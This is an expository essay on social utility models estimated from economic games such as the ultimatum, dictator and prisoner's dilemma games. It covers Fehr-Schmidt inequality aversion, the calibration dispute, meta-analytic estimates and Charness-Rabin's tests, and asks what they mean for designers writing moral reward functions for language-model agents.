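# What decades of estimated social preference models offer designers of moral reward functions

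## Social utility functions and moral rewards: the background

A social utility function is a formula that scores an outcome by what the decision-maker receives and what other people receive, do or intend. Since the late 1990s, experimental economists have fitted such formulas to choices in simple games, where people give away money they could keep and sometimes pay to take money from someone else. A moral reward is an explicit rule that a designer writes to score an artificial agent's actions or outcomes by a moral standard during training. Moral rewards for language-model agents often have the same mathematical form as the economists' formulas, and economists have had more than two decades to find out where those formulas fail to fit people's choices.

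### One choice, one formula

Suppose a person can keep 10 euros and leave a stranger with nothing, or split the money 5 and 5. Someone who wants only money keeps the 10. Someone who splits has given up 5 euros for the stranger's benefit. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, treat that willingness to sacrifice, whether to help other people or to hurt them, as the mark of a social preference. The simplest formula that allows for it is a weighted average:

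U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here U is the utility score and w is the weight on the stranger's money. Keeping everything scores 10 × (1 − w). The even split scores 5 whatever the weight, so a person who follows the formula splits when w is above one half. A weight of zero means pure self-interest, and a negative weight means spite.

The choice shows only whether w is above or below one half. A person who kept the 10 might next choose between keeping 10 again, with nothing for the other person, and taking 8 each. Sharing now means giving up only 2, so the person will share if w is above 0.2. Someone who keeps the 10 in the first choice and shares in the second therefore has a w between 0.2 and 0.5, and more choices with other amounts would narrow the range. Fehr and Charness ask for data of this sort, with many divisions at many different costs, including some in which one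 player gains at the other's expense and some in which both gain or lose together.

### The games

In most of these experiments, one move clearly earns a player the most money, and the players interact anonymously and only once, so they gain nothing from a good reputation. If players systematically choose a different move, that counts as evidence of a social preference.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. Dictators give away about 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness's summary. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Many responders reject lopsided offers, even though a responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount. A proposer who expected such a responder would offer next to nothing, but proposers often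 anticipate rejection, and responders end up with roughly 40% of the money.

The same person may give money away as a dictator and reject a low offer as a responder, and no single weight w can explain both choices. Giving implies a positive weight on the recipient's money. A responder who rejects 2 euros out of 10 gives up 2 euros to destroy the proposer's 8, which requires a w below minus one third in the weighted formula. Economists therefore let the weight depend on who has more. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt used one parameter for behindness aversion (alpha, the dislike of having less than the other person) and another for aheadness aversion (beta, the dislike of having more). Others add a term for reciprocity, which means treating people better or worse according to how they have behaved.

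In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the experimenter triples the money, 10 euros become 30, which is enough to leave both players better off. But a second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member divides an endowment between a private account and a common pot, and the experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it out equally. If four people play and the pot doubles, each euro contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and two euros to the group in total. Many people still contribute, though contributions are often very low in the last round of a repeated game.

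The prisoner's dilemma strips cooperation down to two moves. In its simultaneous form both players choose at once whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, train a language model on a repeated version with these points (the row player's come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
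| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Under the weighted formula, a player with w above one quarter scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and so cooperates even when they know the other player will defect.

In a sequential dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before replying. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) gave 136 participants at Tilburg University six such dilemmas. Participants chose to cooperate 31% of the time in reply to cooperation and 6% of the time in reply to defection. A full plan for this game has three parts (an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection), each a choice between cooperating and defecting, so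 there are eight possible plans.

### From choices to parameters

People are not perfectly consistent. By the weighted formula someone with a w of 0.4 should keep the 10 euros every time, yet the same person, asked ten times, may split on three of them. Economists usually handle this with a logit choice rule, by which a person picks better-scoring options more often but not always. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

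P(A) = exp(U_A / λ) / [exp(U_A / λ) + exp(U_B / λ)]

where exp is the exponential function and lambda (λ) is a noise parameter. With w at 0.4, keeping the money scores 6 and splitting it scores 5. If lambda is 1, the person keeps the money 73% of the time. If lambda is 0.2, the figure is above 99%, and if lambda is 5 it falls to 55%, close to a coin toss.

Maximum likelihood applies the rule in reverse, starting with the observed choices and finding the parameter values that make them most probable. For the person who kept the money seven times and split it three times, with lambda held at 1, a w of 0.4 would give each decision to keep a probability of 0.73 and each split 0.27. Multiplying the ten probabilities together gives about 0.0022. If w were 0.6, the two probabilities would be swapped and the product would be about 0.00004. The choices are therefore some 55 times more probable under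 0.4. A computer makes this comparison across all values of w and finds that the choices are most probable at 0.415, where the probability of keeping the money is 70%.

Ten answers to one question cannot distinguish generosity from noise, though. A completely selfish person with a lambda of 5.9 would also keep the money 70% of the time. A second question can distinguish them by offering a choice between 10 for oneself with nothing for the other person, and 8 for each. The person with a w of 0.415 and a lambda of 1 would take the 10 about 10% of the time, while the selfish but erratic person would take it about 58% of the time.

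Even a well-designed set of questions can leave one person's parameters very uncertain. *Representative agent and participant-specific models*, a chapter by Bland in an online textbook, analyzes the 78 choices that one participant made in modified dictator games run by Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk. The best-fitting alpha was 0.05 and the best-fitting beta 0.16. A Bayesian estimate of the same model gave 95% ranges of −0.26 to 0.51 for alpha and −0.22 to 0.49 for beta, so it is still unclear whether this person dislikes being behind or rather enjoys it. Pooling many people's choices narrows such ranges, but the result describes a representative agent, a single set of parameters that treats everyone's choices as if one person had made them.

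Comparing lambda across studies requires care. Bland reports 0.0082 for this participant but multiplies utility by lambda, whereas van Leeuwen and Alger divide by it. Under their convention, the figure would be about 122. Lambda also depends on the scale used for payoffs. For the same 109 participants, van Leeuwen and Alger's representative agent had a lambda of 0.25 with payoffs on a logarithmic scale and 7.62 with payoffs in points.

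The logit rule is also just one possible assumption about why choices vary. Conte and Moffatt (2010), in *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences*, distinguish three accounts: a random component in the value of each option (the family to which the logit rule belongs), errors in working out the best option, and variation in the preferences themselves. An estimate of alpha or beta depends on which account the analyst picked.

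### Judging a formula

The most direct measure of a formula is its fit, the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Analysts report the logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, which is negative and closer to zero when the fit is better. For Bland's participant it was −38.1, compared with −54.1 for a formula that gives each option a 50% chance in all 78 choices.

Fit alone flatters complicated formulas, because an extra parameter can never make the best achievable fit worse, even if the parameter is meaningless. Two common scores charge for each one:

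- AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2d
- BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + d × ln(n)

Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, ln is the natural logarithm and a lower score is better. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more observations. Bland's three-parameter model has an AIC of 82.2, including a penalty of 6. A purely selfish formula needs only lambda, so it would have a lower AIC with any log-likelihood above −40.1. Including alpha and beta is therefore justified under AIC only if together they raise the log-likelihood by at least two points.

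Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test because the model must predict choices that the analyst did not use to estimate it. Van Leeuwen and Alger used the six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, with the trust and ultimatum games reduced to four possible plans each. They estimated each person's parameters on 17 of the 18 games, predicted that person's plan in the remaining game, and repeated this for every game. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time. The self-interest formula was right 48.1% of the time, and a formula with alpha and beta was right 53.5% of the time. Most of the gain over guessing therefore came from assuming that people want money, and the two social parameters added about five percentage points.

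Leaving one trust game out of the data and predicting behaviour in it is a fairly easy test, because five very similar games remain. It is harder to predict behaviour in a different kind of game, or the same person's choices months later. These harder tests matter more to a designer, whose agent will meet situations nobody listed in advance.

### Rewards, written and learned

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess has a ready-made reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no obvious score. Rawat and Rust borrow the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and treating a stranger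 fairly is surely no easier to score.

A language model has already learned from a great deal of text before it receives a reward of this kind. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on examples or by reward, and changes its internal parameters. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, contrast it with prompting, which changes only the instructions. They use a utility function to work out the best answer to each game, then fine-tune the model on examples to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. Tennant and colleagues fine-tune by reward. Their model plays the prisoner's dilemma, and a written rule scores each move.

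Developers more often learn the reward from human ratings. Raters compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer, and the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. The fitting step commonly uses the logit rule again, with answers in place of sums of money. Tennant and colleagues object that overseers never see the values in such a reward stated, and that those values depend heavily on who the raters were.

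Anyone can inspect a written reward. One that Tennant and colleagues use is the sum of both players' points, which ranks outcomes exactly as the weighted formula does with w at one half. It would give the same score to keeping 10 euros and to splitting them. The drawback, which Tennant and colleagues concede, is that the designer has to specify the reward for a particular environment, whereas raters can compare answers on any subject. A rule about points in a prisoner's dilemma cannot be applied to a conversation that has no points.

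### Opposite directions

Economists infer a utility function from people's choices, whereas designers write a reward function to produce the choices they want from an agent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a wider version of this split. Economics has an "inference culture", in which researchers try to recover people's objectives from data. Reinforcement learning belongs to a "control culture", in which researchers usually take the objective as given and try to compute the behaviour that best serves it.

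Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from human behaviour and then train an agent to pursue it. Rawat and Rust show that this field and the econometrics of choice independently developed closely related mathematics, including the same logit formula, and that in both, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The generous person and the selfish, erratic one are an example. This ambiguity does not matter to an economist who only wants to predict the next choice between 10 for oneself and 5 each, but if a designer picks the wrong one of the two formulas, the agent will behave differently than the right formula would make it when the choice is between 10 for oneself and 8 each.

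Economists use social utility functions descriptively, to match the choices people make, while designers use them normatively, to specify the choices an agent ought to make. Lu and colleagues do both with a single formula. They first fit it to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise how the model already behaves. They then set the parameters themselves and train copies of the model to follow the formula.

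## Inequality aversion: the Fehr-Schmidt model and the dispute over its parameters

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt asked whether one simple formula could produce a group of experimental results that seemed to contradict one another, if some people cared about equality and the rest cared only about money. They note that most proposers in ultimatum games offer between 40% and 50% of the money, yet when several proposers compete for a single responder, the responder ends up with practically all of it. In the public goods experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Simon Gächter allowed group members to pay to punish one another, about 80% contributed everything they had.

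### The formula

With two players, the utility of person i is

U_i = x_i − α_i × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the person's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. Each "max" term equals the gap when the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one penalty applies at a time. Take someone with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25. Having 8 euros while the other person has 2 scores 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, which beats the 5 points from an even split. Having 2 while the other has 8 scores 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so this person would rather both got nothing.

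The formula is the weighted average from the previous section, except that the weight w equals beta when the person is ahead and minus alpha when the person is behind.

In a group of n people, the formula averages the gaps:

U_i = x_i − [α_i / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The sums run over the other n − 1 members. Each person compares only their own payoff with the payoffs of others, so a gap between two other members does not lower that person's utility.

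Fehr and Schmidt required beta to be at least zero, below one and no larger than alpha. A person with a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a euro and giving it to someone poorer. A person with a beta of 1 would be willing to throw the euro away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. The model sets no upper limit on alpha. Someone with an alpha of 4 would pay 1 euro to reduce a richer player's payoff by 1.25 euros. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people have a negative beta and enjoy being ahead, but left such people out of the model because they would hardly change its predictions for these games.

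The formula also needs a reference group and a standard of fairness. The choice is easy in the laboratory, because anonymous strangers who are assigned roles at random have little reason to expect anything except equal payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt regarded the choice outside the laboratory as an empirical question.

### Responders and dictators

Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the pot, less than half. Accepting gives the responder s and leaves a gap of 1 − 2s, so it scores s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting scores zero. The responder therefore accepts when

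s > α / (1 + 2α)

and rejects anything smaller. An alpha of one third puts the threshold at 20% of the pot, and an alpha of 0.75 puts it at 30%. However large alpha gets, the threshold never reaches one half.

For a dictator who gives away a share s of no more than half, the score is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

(1 − β) − (1 − 2β) × s

This score is linear in s. If beta is below 0.5, every cent given away lowers the score, so the dictator keeps everything. If beta is above 0.5, every cent given away raises the score until the two players have equal amounts, so the dictator gives half.

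In a dictator game experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave nothing and 20% gave half, while 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that such data clearly refute their prediction that dictators give either nothing or half. They pointed out that a curved penalty for being ahead would allow gifts in between, but kept a linear one because it made the model easier to use.

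### Why fair people can act selfishly

The formula predicts behavior better when proposers compete. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers made offers and the responder could take only the highest. A proposer who loses earns nothing and falls behind the responder, but one who offers slightly more than the others earns some money and ends up ahead of the losers. Since no proposer can bring about equality alone, the formula predicts that even people who care about it will keep outbidding one another until the responder gets everything, whatever their alpha and beta.

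In a public goods game, a contributor who gets back a fraction a of each euro loses 1 − a and can gain at most β from reduced inequality, so anyone whose β is below 1 − a contributes nothing. Others might be willing to contribute, but they dislike ending up with less than a free rider. In a group of four where each contributed euro returns 50 cents to each member, a single free rider makes zero contributions the only equilibrium.

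When group members can punish each other, alpha supports cooperation, because people who have fallen behind a free rider will pay to cut the free rider's earnings, and the threat persuades selfish members to contribute. For the punishment experiment, Fehr and Schmidt used a return to each member of 40 cents per euro contributed and a cost of about 20 cents for each euro removed. With those figures, one member of a group of four could sustain full contributions if that person had an alpha of at least 1.5 and a beta of at least 0.6.

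### The 1999 distribution

To go from what could happen to what should happen, Fehr and Schmidt needed to know how common each kind of person was. They chose four types that roughly matched ultimatum experiments:

| Share of people | Alpha | Beta | Rejects offers below | Offers as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
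| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% |

The first type is selfish but offers a third of the pot because that offer gives it the highest expected payoff. If it offered a quarter, it would keep 75% of the pot, but only 60% of responders would accept, for an expected payoff of 45%. With an offer of a third, 90% accept and the expected payoff is 60%. Everyone would accept four ninths, but the proposer would keep only 56%.

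Fehr and Schmidt applied the same four types to other games. In a public goods game without punishment, the chance that all four members of a group have a beta above 0.5 is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.6%, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will free-ride. In the experiments, 73% did. With punishment, Fehr and Schmidt calculated a 61% chance that a random group contains the enforcers it needs, and described the observed 80% as roughly consistent with that. They called the exercise a rather crude test.

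### Bolton and Ockenfels

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a rival model at about the same time and published it in 2000 as *ERC: A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition*. In their model, people care about their own payoff and their own share of the total:

U_i = v_i(x_i, σ_i), where σ_i = x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n)

For any given payoff, a person is happiest when σ_i equals 1/n, an equal share. Bolton and Ockenfels left the exact shape of v open. Their two-player illustration subtracts a squared penalty:

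U_i = a × x_i − (b/2) × (σ_i − 1/2)²

Because the penalty is curved, a dictator may give something but less than half. With 10 euros to divide, a = 1 and b = 50, the dictator maximizes utility by giving 3 euros.

In larger groups, the two models can differ on what counts as inequality. Compare a group of three where everyone has 5 euros with one where you have 5 and the others have 0 and 10. Your share is one third in both groups, so Bolton and Ockenfels's formula gives you the same score. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives you a lower score in the second group, by 2.5 × (α + β), because you are behind one person and ahead of another.

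Fehr and Schmidt, commenting on a 1997 draft, argued that this matters for punishment. If three people contribute and one free-rides, the contributors fall below the group average. Taking a euro from anyone else raises a contributor's share equally, so under the model contributors have no reason to single out the free rider, who was nearly always the target in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Fehr and Schmidt also objected that a penalty that vanishes close to equality can never lead a dictator who wants more money to give exactly half. Both objections seem right to me as far as the experiments go, but the curved penalty that rules out giving exactly half also produces gifts between zero and half, which Fehr and Schmidt's linear penalty cannot.

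### Were the parameters chosen to fit?

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked accepted that social preferences exist but criticized how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their parameters. In *Experimental economics* (2010), they use the inequity aversion literature as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. Shaked had already set out much of the technical case in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) that the criticism was unfounded.

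The most damaging charge concerns the beta of 0.6. A proposer who offers half must have a beta of at least 0.5, but that offer is consistent with both 0.55 and 0.95. Shaked pointed out that the punishment experiment requires a beta of at least 0.6, because contributors got back 40 cents of each euro, and beta plus that return of 0.4 must be at least 1. A market game with competing responders requires a beta below 0.83. A beta of 0.6 satisfies both conditions, and according to Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt conceded in 2005 that data from the games they meant to explain had influenced their choice.

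Fehr and Schmidt answered that they were happy to call the exercise a "parameterization" and had never claimed that the ultimatum data identified a unique distribution. The 1999 text supports them on that. But the punishment result depends heavily on which distribution they chose. If the top 40% had a beta of 0.55, they would make the same ultimatum offers, but nobody would qualify as an enforcer, and the calculation that gave 61% would give zero. The punishment result therefore shows that some parameters fit both games, but it cannot count as a prediction from one game to the other.

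Shaked also complained that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a perfect correlation between alpha and beta, about which the ultimatum data contain no information. This complaint is weaker because the model already requires beta to be no larger than alpha. Given the two separate lists of values, everyone with an alpha of 0 must have a beta of 0, which uses up all the zero betas. Everyone with an alpha of 0.5 must then have a beta of 0.25, and everyone else 0.6. The pairing therefore follows from the restriction on beta, which is the assumption that needs defending. If alpha and beta are instead drawn independently, without this restriction, the same enforcement conditions give about 24% rather than 61%.

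Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had compared their model with a version of the punishment experiment in which groups stayed together, where cooperation was higher than among changing groups of strangers. Fehr and Schmidt replied that lower contributions would not contradict the model, because with enough enforcers it has equilibria at every contribution level from zero to the full endowment. That is true, but a model that permits every contribution level gains little support from any one of them. In the game without punishment, the model and pure self-interest both predict that almost everyone will free ride, so those data cannot support alpha and beta over self-interest either.

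In three later papers on contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors replaced the four types with two, making 60% of people selfish and giving the other 40% an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6. Binmore and Shaked accused them of feeling free to change the parameters when new data arrived. Fehr and Schmidt said they had simplified the distribution because four types made the mathematics very tedious. They also said they had used the same two types in all three papers and had not designed those experiments to test the theory.

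The explanation is believable, and Fehr and Schmidt disclosed the change in the contract papers, but the simplified distribution fits the original ultimatum game less well than the old one did. In the two-type population, responders reject offers below 40% of the pot with a probability of 40% and accept all other offers. A selfish proposer would therefore expect to keep 60% of the pot whether they offered nothing or 40%. Yet in the ultimatum experiments that Fehr and Schmidt had collected, fewer than 4% of offers were below 20%.

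The contract experiments also show how good averages can hide poor individual predictions. In one, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and an average wage of 15.0, and the actual averages were 5.2 and 15.0. But the average bonus was 10.4, against a predicted 6.2. Many employers paid bonuses that neither maximised their earnings nor equalised payoffs, and some paid a bonus in one round and withheld it in another after the same effort. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this, but argued that the theory still explained why contracts with voluntary bonuses did better than contracts with generous wages paid upfront. That prediction did not depend on the shares of fair and selfish people.

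Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory, but they didn't say which norm a given game would trigger. Fehr and Schmidt fairly objected that theorists who can choose a different norm for each game can fit any outcome, because any division of the money can result from some Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in both the ultimatum game and the game with competing proposers. Fehr and Schmidt's own prediction for competing proposers rules out almost every outcome and needs no calibration.

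Another defence, Eckel and Gintis's *Blaming the Messenger* (2009), called the critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked maintained in a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had challenged their facts. They have the stronger case on the calibration. The four types are an illustration that economists later used as a benchmark, including in work with policy recommendations. The ultimatum data did not settle the choices behind these types, so anyone who copies the types into a reward copies those choices too.

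### Two decades of estimates

Since 1999 many researchers have estimated alpha and beta statistically. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles in the December 2022 version of their paper. Giving more weight to precise estimates and allowing for several estimates from one study, they found:

| | Mean | 95% interval | Lowest and highest estimate |
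|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha** | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 | −0.46 and 4.50 |
| **Beta** | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 | −2.12 and 0.97 |

The mean beta is close to the 0.315 implied by the 1999 distribution, but the mean alpha is little more than half of the original 0.85. An earlier version from July 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, covered 26 articles and reported a mean alpha of 0.426 and a mean beta of 0.290, so the averages changed only modestly as more articles were added.

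The intervals describe uncertainty about the means, and individual estimates vary far more widely. The median alpha is 0.12, and 57 of the 145 alpha estimates are zero or negative. Differences between studies account for about 58% of the variation in alpha and 66% of the variation in beta. Nearly all the rest comes from differences among estimates within the same study, and very little from sampling error.

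Nunnari and Pozzi also found little support for the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Alpha exceeded beta in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Most of these estimates are averages for groups of participants, so they do not settle how the parameters are related in individuals, but they do not support the perfect correlation in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper.

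The estimates depend heavily on the type of task. In games where both players' actions affect the payoffs, Nunnari and Pozzi's regressions imply an average alpha of 0.83 and an average beta of 0.23. When only one person chooses between divisions of money, alpha falls to 0.24 and beta rises to 0.37. The most likely reason alpha differs is that a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer as well as avoiding inequality, and both motives raise the estimated alpha. A designer who takes an alpha from ultimatum games may therefore build retaliation into a term meant to represent a dislike of inequality.

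The effect of who took part is less clear. Students and other participants did not differ reliably, although the July version had found that adults outside universities were less averse to being behind. Participants in Southern Europe (which here includes France and Turkey) had an average beta of about 0.48, compared with 0.28 in both Northern Europe and the United States. The regional figures are tentative because only six of the 42 studies came from Southern Europe and three from China.

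Nunnari and Pozzi tested for publication bias. They found fewer imprecise negative estimates of alpha than expected, and correcting for this lowered the mean alpha to 0.34 and raised the mean beta to 0.40. They still concluded that there was no compelling evidence of bias, partly because some common tasks cannot produce negative values.

### What happens to the average person

It is tempting to put the two means into the formula and treat the result as a typical human being. With an alpha of 0.467, this person rejects offers below

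0.467 / (1 + 2 × 0.467) = 0.24

or 24% of the pot, which sounds plausible enough. The range of alphas in the 95% interval gives thresholds from 19% to 28%.

As a dictator, the same person gives nothing, because 0.331 is below 0.5. The top of the interval and the mean corrected for publication bias are also below 0.5. Yet Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that people give away about 28% on average, somewhat more than the 20% in Fehr and Charness's summary. A person with the average parameter is thus less generous than the people whose choices went into that average.

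Part of the loss comes from averaging the parameters before working out the choices. The 1999 distribution makes this easy to see, whatever its other faults:

| | Average gift by dictators | Responders who accept an offer of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Four types** | 20% | 60% |
| **One person with their average alpha and beta** | 0% | 0% |

In the four-type distribution, 40% of dictators have a beta of 0.6 and give half, while the rest give nothing, so the average gift is 20%. But a dictator with the population's average beta, 0.315, would give nothing. A responder with the average alpha, 0.85, would reject any offer below 31%, including some offers that most of the population would accept. Behaviour changes abruptly at these thresholds, and an average does not show how many people are on each side. This is one reason later researchers estimated types directly.

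Even if designers keep the types, the model will not reproduce the 60% of Forsythe's dictators who gave more than nothing but less than half, because its penalty for being ahead is linear. If the penalty is instead γ × (1 − 2s)², where s is the share given and γ (gamma) sets the penalty's strength, the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8γ). A gamma of 0.57 then yields a gift of 28%. But gamma is a different parameter from beta, and designers cannot calculate it from the published mean of beta. Only four of the 289 estimates in the meta-analysis come from a model with a curved penalty.

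Copying only alpha and beta also drops the noise parameter, lambda. Suppose the average person divides 10 euros in whole euros and chooses by the logit rule with a lambda of 1. Giving nothing is the most likely choice, but the average gift is about 16% of the money. Without lambda, the same alpha and beta produce a dictator who keeps all 10 euros every time.

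## Equality against total payoff: experiments that separated the motives

A dictator who gives a stranger half of 10 euros may dislike being ahead, or may want to help whoever has least. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, either motive appears as a beta above 0.5. If the experimenter doubles every euro given, the dictator may also want to maximize the total payoff. A designer needs to know which motive an estimated beta reflects, because an agent that pursues equality will behave differently from one that pursues the total whenever the two goals conflict.

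Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), illustrate the problem with three ways of paying three people. Person 2 chooses:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| **B** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| **C** | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 |

If only A and B are available, person 2 would pick B whether they dislike inequality, want the largest total, or have maximin preferences, meaning they want the lowest payoff to be as high as possible. Adding C separates the first motive from the other two, because C pays everyone more than B does and only a dislike of inequality would lead person 2 to turn it down for B. That dislike would have to be strong. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, person 2 prefers B to C only if alpha and beta add up to more than 4, and of the four types in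 the 1999 distribution, only the 10% with an alpha of 4 meet that condition.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), found this overlap of motives in most of the games that had inspired the inequality-aversion models. Rejecting a low ultimatum offer, for instance, both punishes the proposer and narrows the gap in payoffs. In the usual cooperation games, helping another player also narrows the gap. The models might have fit well only because these games gave people no chance to be generous in a way that increased inequality, or to harm someone who hadn't provoked them.

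### One formula for several motives

Charness and Rabin also use a weighted average of two payoffs, here those of player B, who makes the choice, and player A. The weight w on A's payoff is ρ (rho) when B is ahead and σ (sigma) when B is behind. If A has misbehaved, by pursuing A's own interest at the expense of the joint good, θ (theta) is added to the weight. (Charness and Rabin define theta with the opposite sign but report their estimates with this one.)

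Without theta, this is the two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula with rho in place of beta and sigma in place of minus alpha. Charness and Rabin dropped the restrictions on the signs, so different ranges describe different people:

- **Inequality-averse:** rho is positive and sigma is negative. B helps when ahead and would like to pull A down when behind.
- **Competitive:** both are zero or negative, and B wants to do well compared with A.
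- **Social-welfare:** both are positive, with rho at least as large as sigma. B always prefers more for both, but cares more about A when A has less.

Charness and Rabin then ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, who made 1,697 decisions. In some games, B chose between two outcomes. In others, A could first take a fixed outcome or leave the choice to B. B chose without knowing what A had done, but knew that the choice would count only if A had left it to B. The table shows six of B's choices. The last column is calculated from the estimates discussed below.

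| B's options (A's payoff, B's payoff) | What A gave up first | B's who chose the second option | Share implied by the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | A had no move | 69% | 53% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | A had no move | 48%, 50% | 44% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | (550, 550) | 7%, 18% | 30% |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | A had no move | 0% | 4% |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | (500, 500) or (750, 750) | 9%, 12% | 10% |
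| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | A had no move | 33% | 62% |

In the second row, about half the participants in each city paid 25 units so that A would receive 350 more, although this left them with far less than A. Nobody with a positive alpha would do that, except by mistake. The best evidence for inequality aversion is in the first row, where 31% limited A to 400 when it cost them nothing, but a competitive person would do the same.

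When A had played no part, none of the 36 people choosing between (800, 200) and (0, 0) picked (0, 0), even though ultimatum responders often reject such a division. When A had turned down an equal split first, 6 out of 58 picked (0, 0). This suggests that provocation matters more than the gap in payoffs, but 6 out of 58 is a low rate. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that similar studies found more rejections, and that their own results do not rule out inequality aversion in ultimatum games.

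A's misbehaviour had its largest effect on B's generosity. In the third row, A had passed up 550 each for a chance at 750, and the share of B's willing to pay 25 units to help fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal". They did not find that B's rewarded kindness here. When A had given up a large payoff that would have left B with nothing, 38% or 39% of B's made the sacrifice, somewhat fewer than when A had no move.

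### What the estimates say about the average player

Fitting the formula with a logit rule to all 903 of B's decisions gave a rho of 0.424, a sigma of 0.023 and a theta of −0.111. A player puts 42% of the weight on the other's payoff when ahead and about 2% when behind. If the other player has misbehaved, these weights fall to 31% and −9%.

Most of the improvement in fit comes from rho. A model with self-interest alone has a log-likelihood of −593.4, and adding rho raises it to −527.9. Adding sigma to that model raises it to −527.7, so a negative sigma (a positive alpha) explains almost nothing on these data. Adding theta instead of sigma raises it to −523.7. By this measure, the most useful short description of the average participant is someone who cares about people who have less, but not as much when those people misbehave.

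The last column of the table shows where even that description fails. The formula predicts about the right rate of destroying money, 10%, but only because it includes noise in people's choices. After misbehaviour, (800, 200) still scores 147 and destroying everything scores 0, so someone who always picked the higher-scoring option would never reject (800, 200). A designer who copied the three weights but left out the noise would get an agent that tolerates any such treatment. The formula also understates how much people withdraw concern after misbehaviour, and it predicts the wrong majority choice in the last row. Two thirds of participants chose (300, 600) there, although it scores 473 and (700, 500) scores 505. The score for (300, 600) is lower because the formula gives A's low payoff so much weight when B is ahead.

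In the first row, most people gave A the extra money and a sizeable minority withheld it. Averaging the two groups gives a sigma near zero, so that value doesn't mean that people who are behind are indifferent. Charness and Rabin did not estimate individual weights because each person had made too few choices. They also caution that their fitted values depend on which games they chose.

Two further games removed self-interest altogether. A third player, C, chose payoffs for A and B while C's own payoff was fixed and hidden. With (400, 400) against (750, 375), 54% of C's chose the larger total. With (400, 400) against (1,200, 0), only 18% did. Charness and Rabin's general model has a criterion for such choices:

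W = δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff

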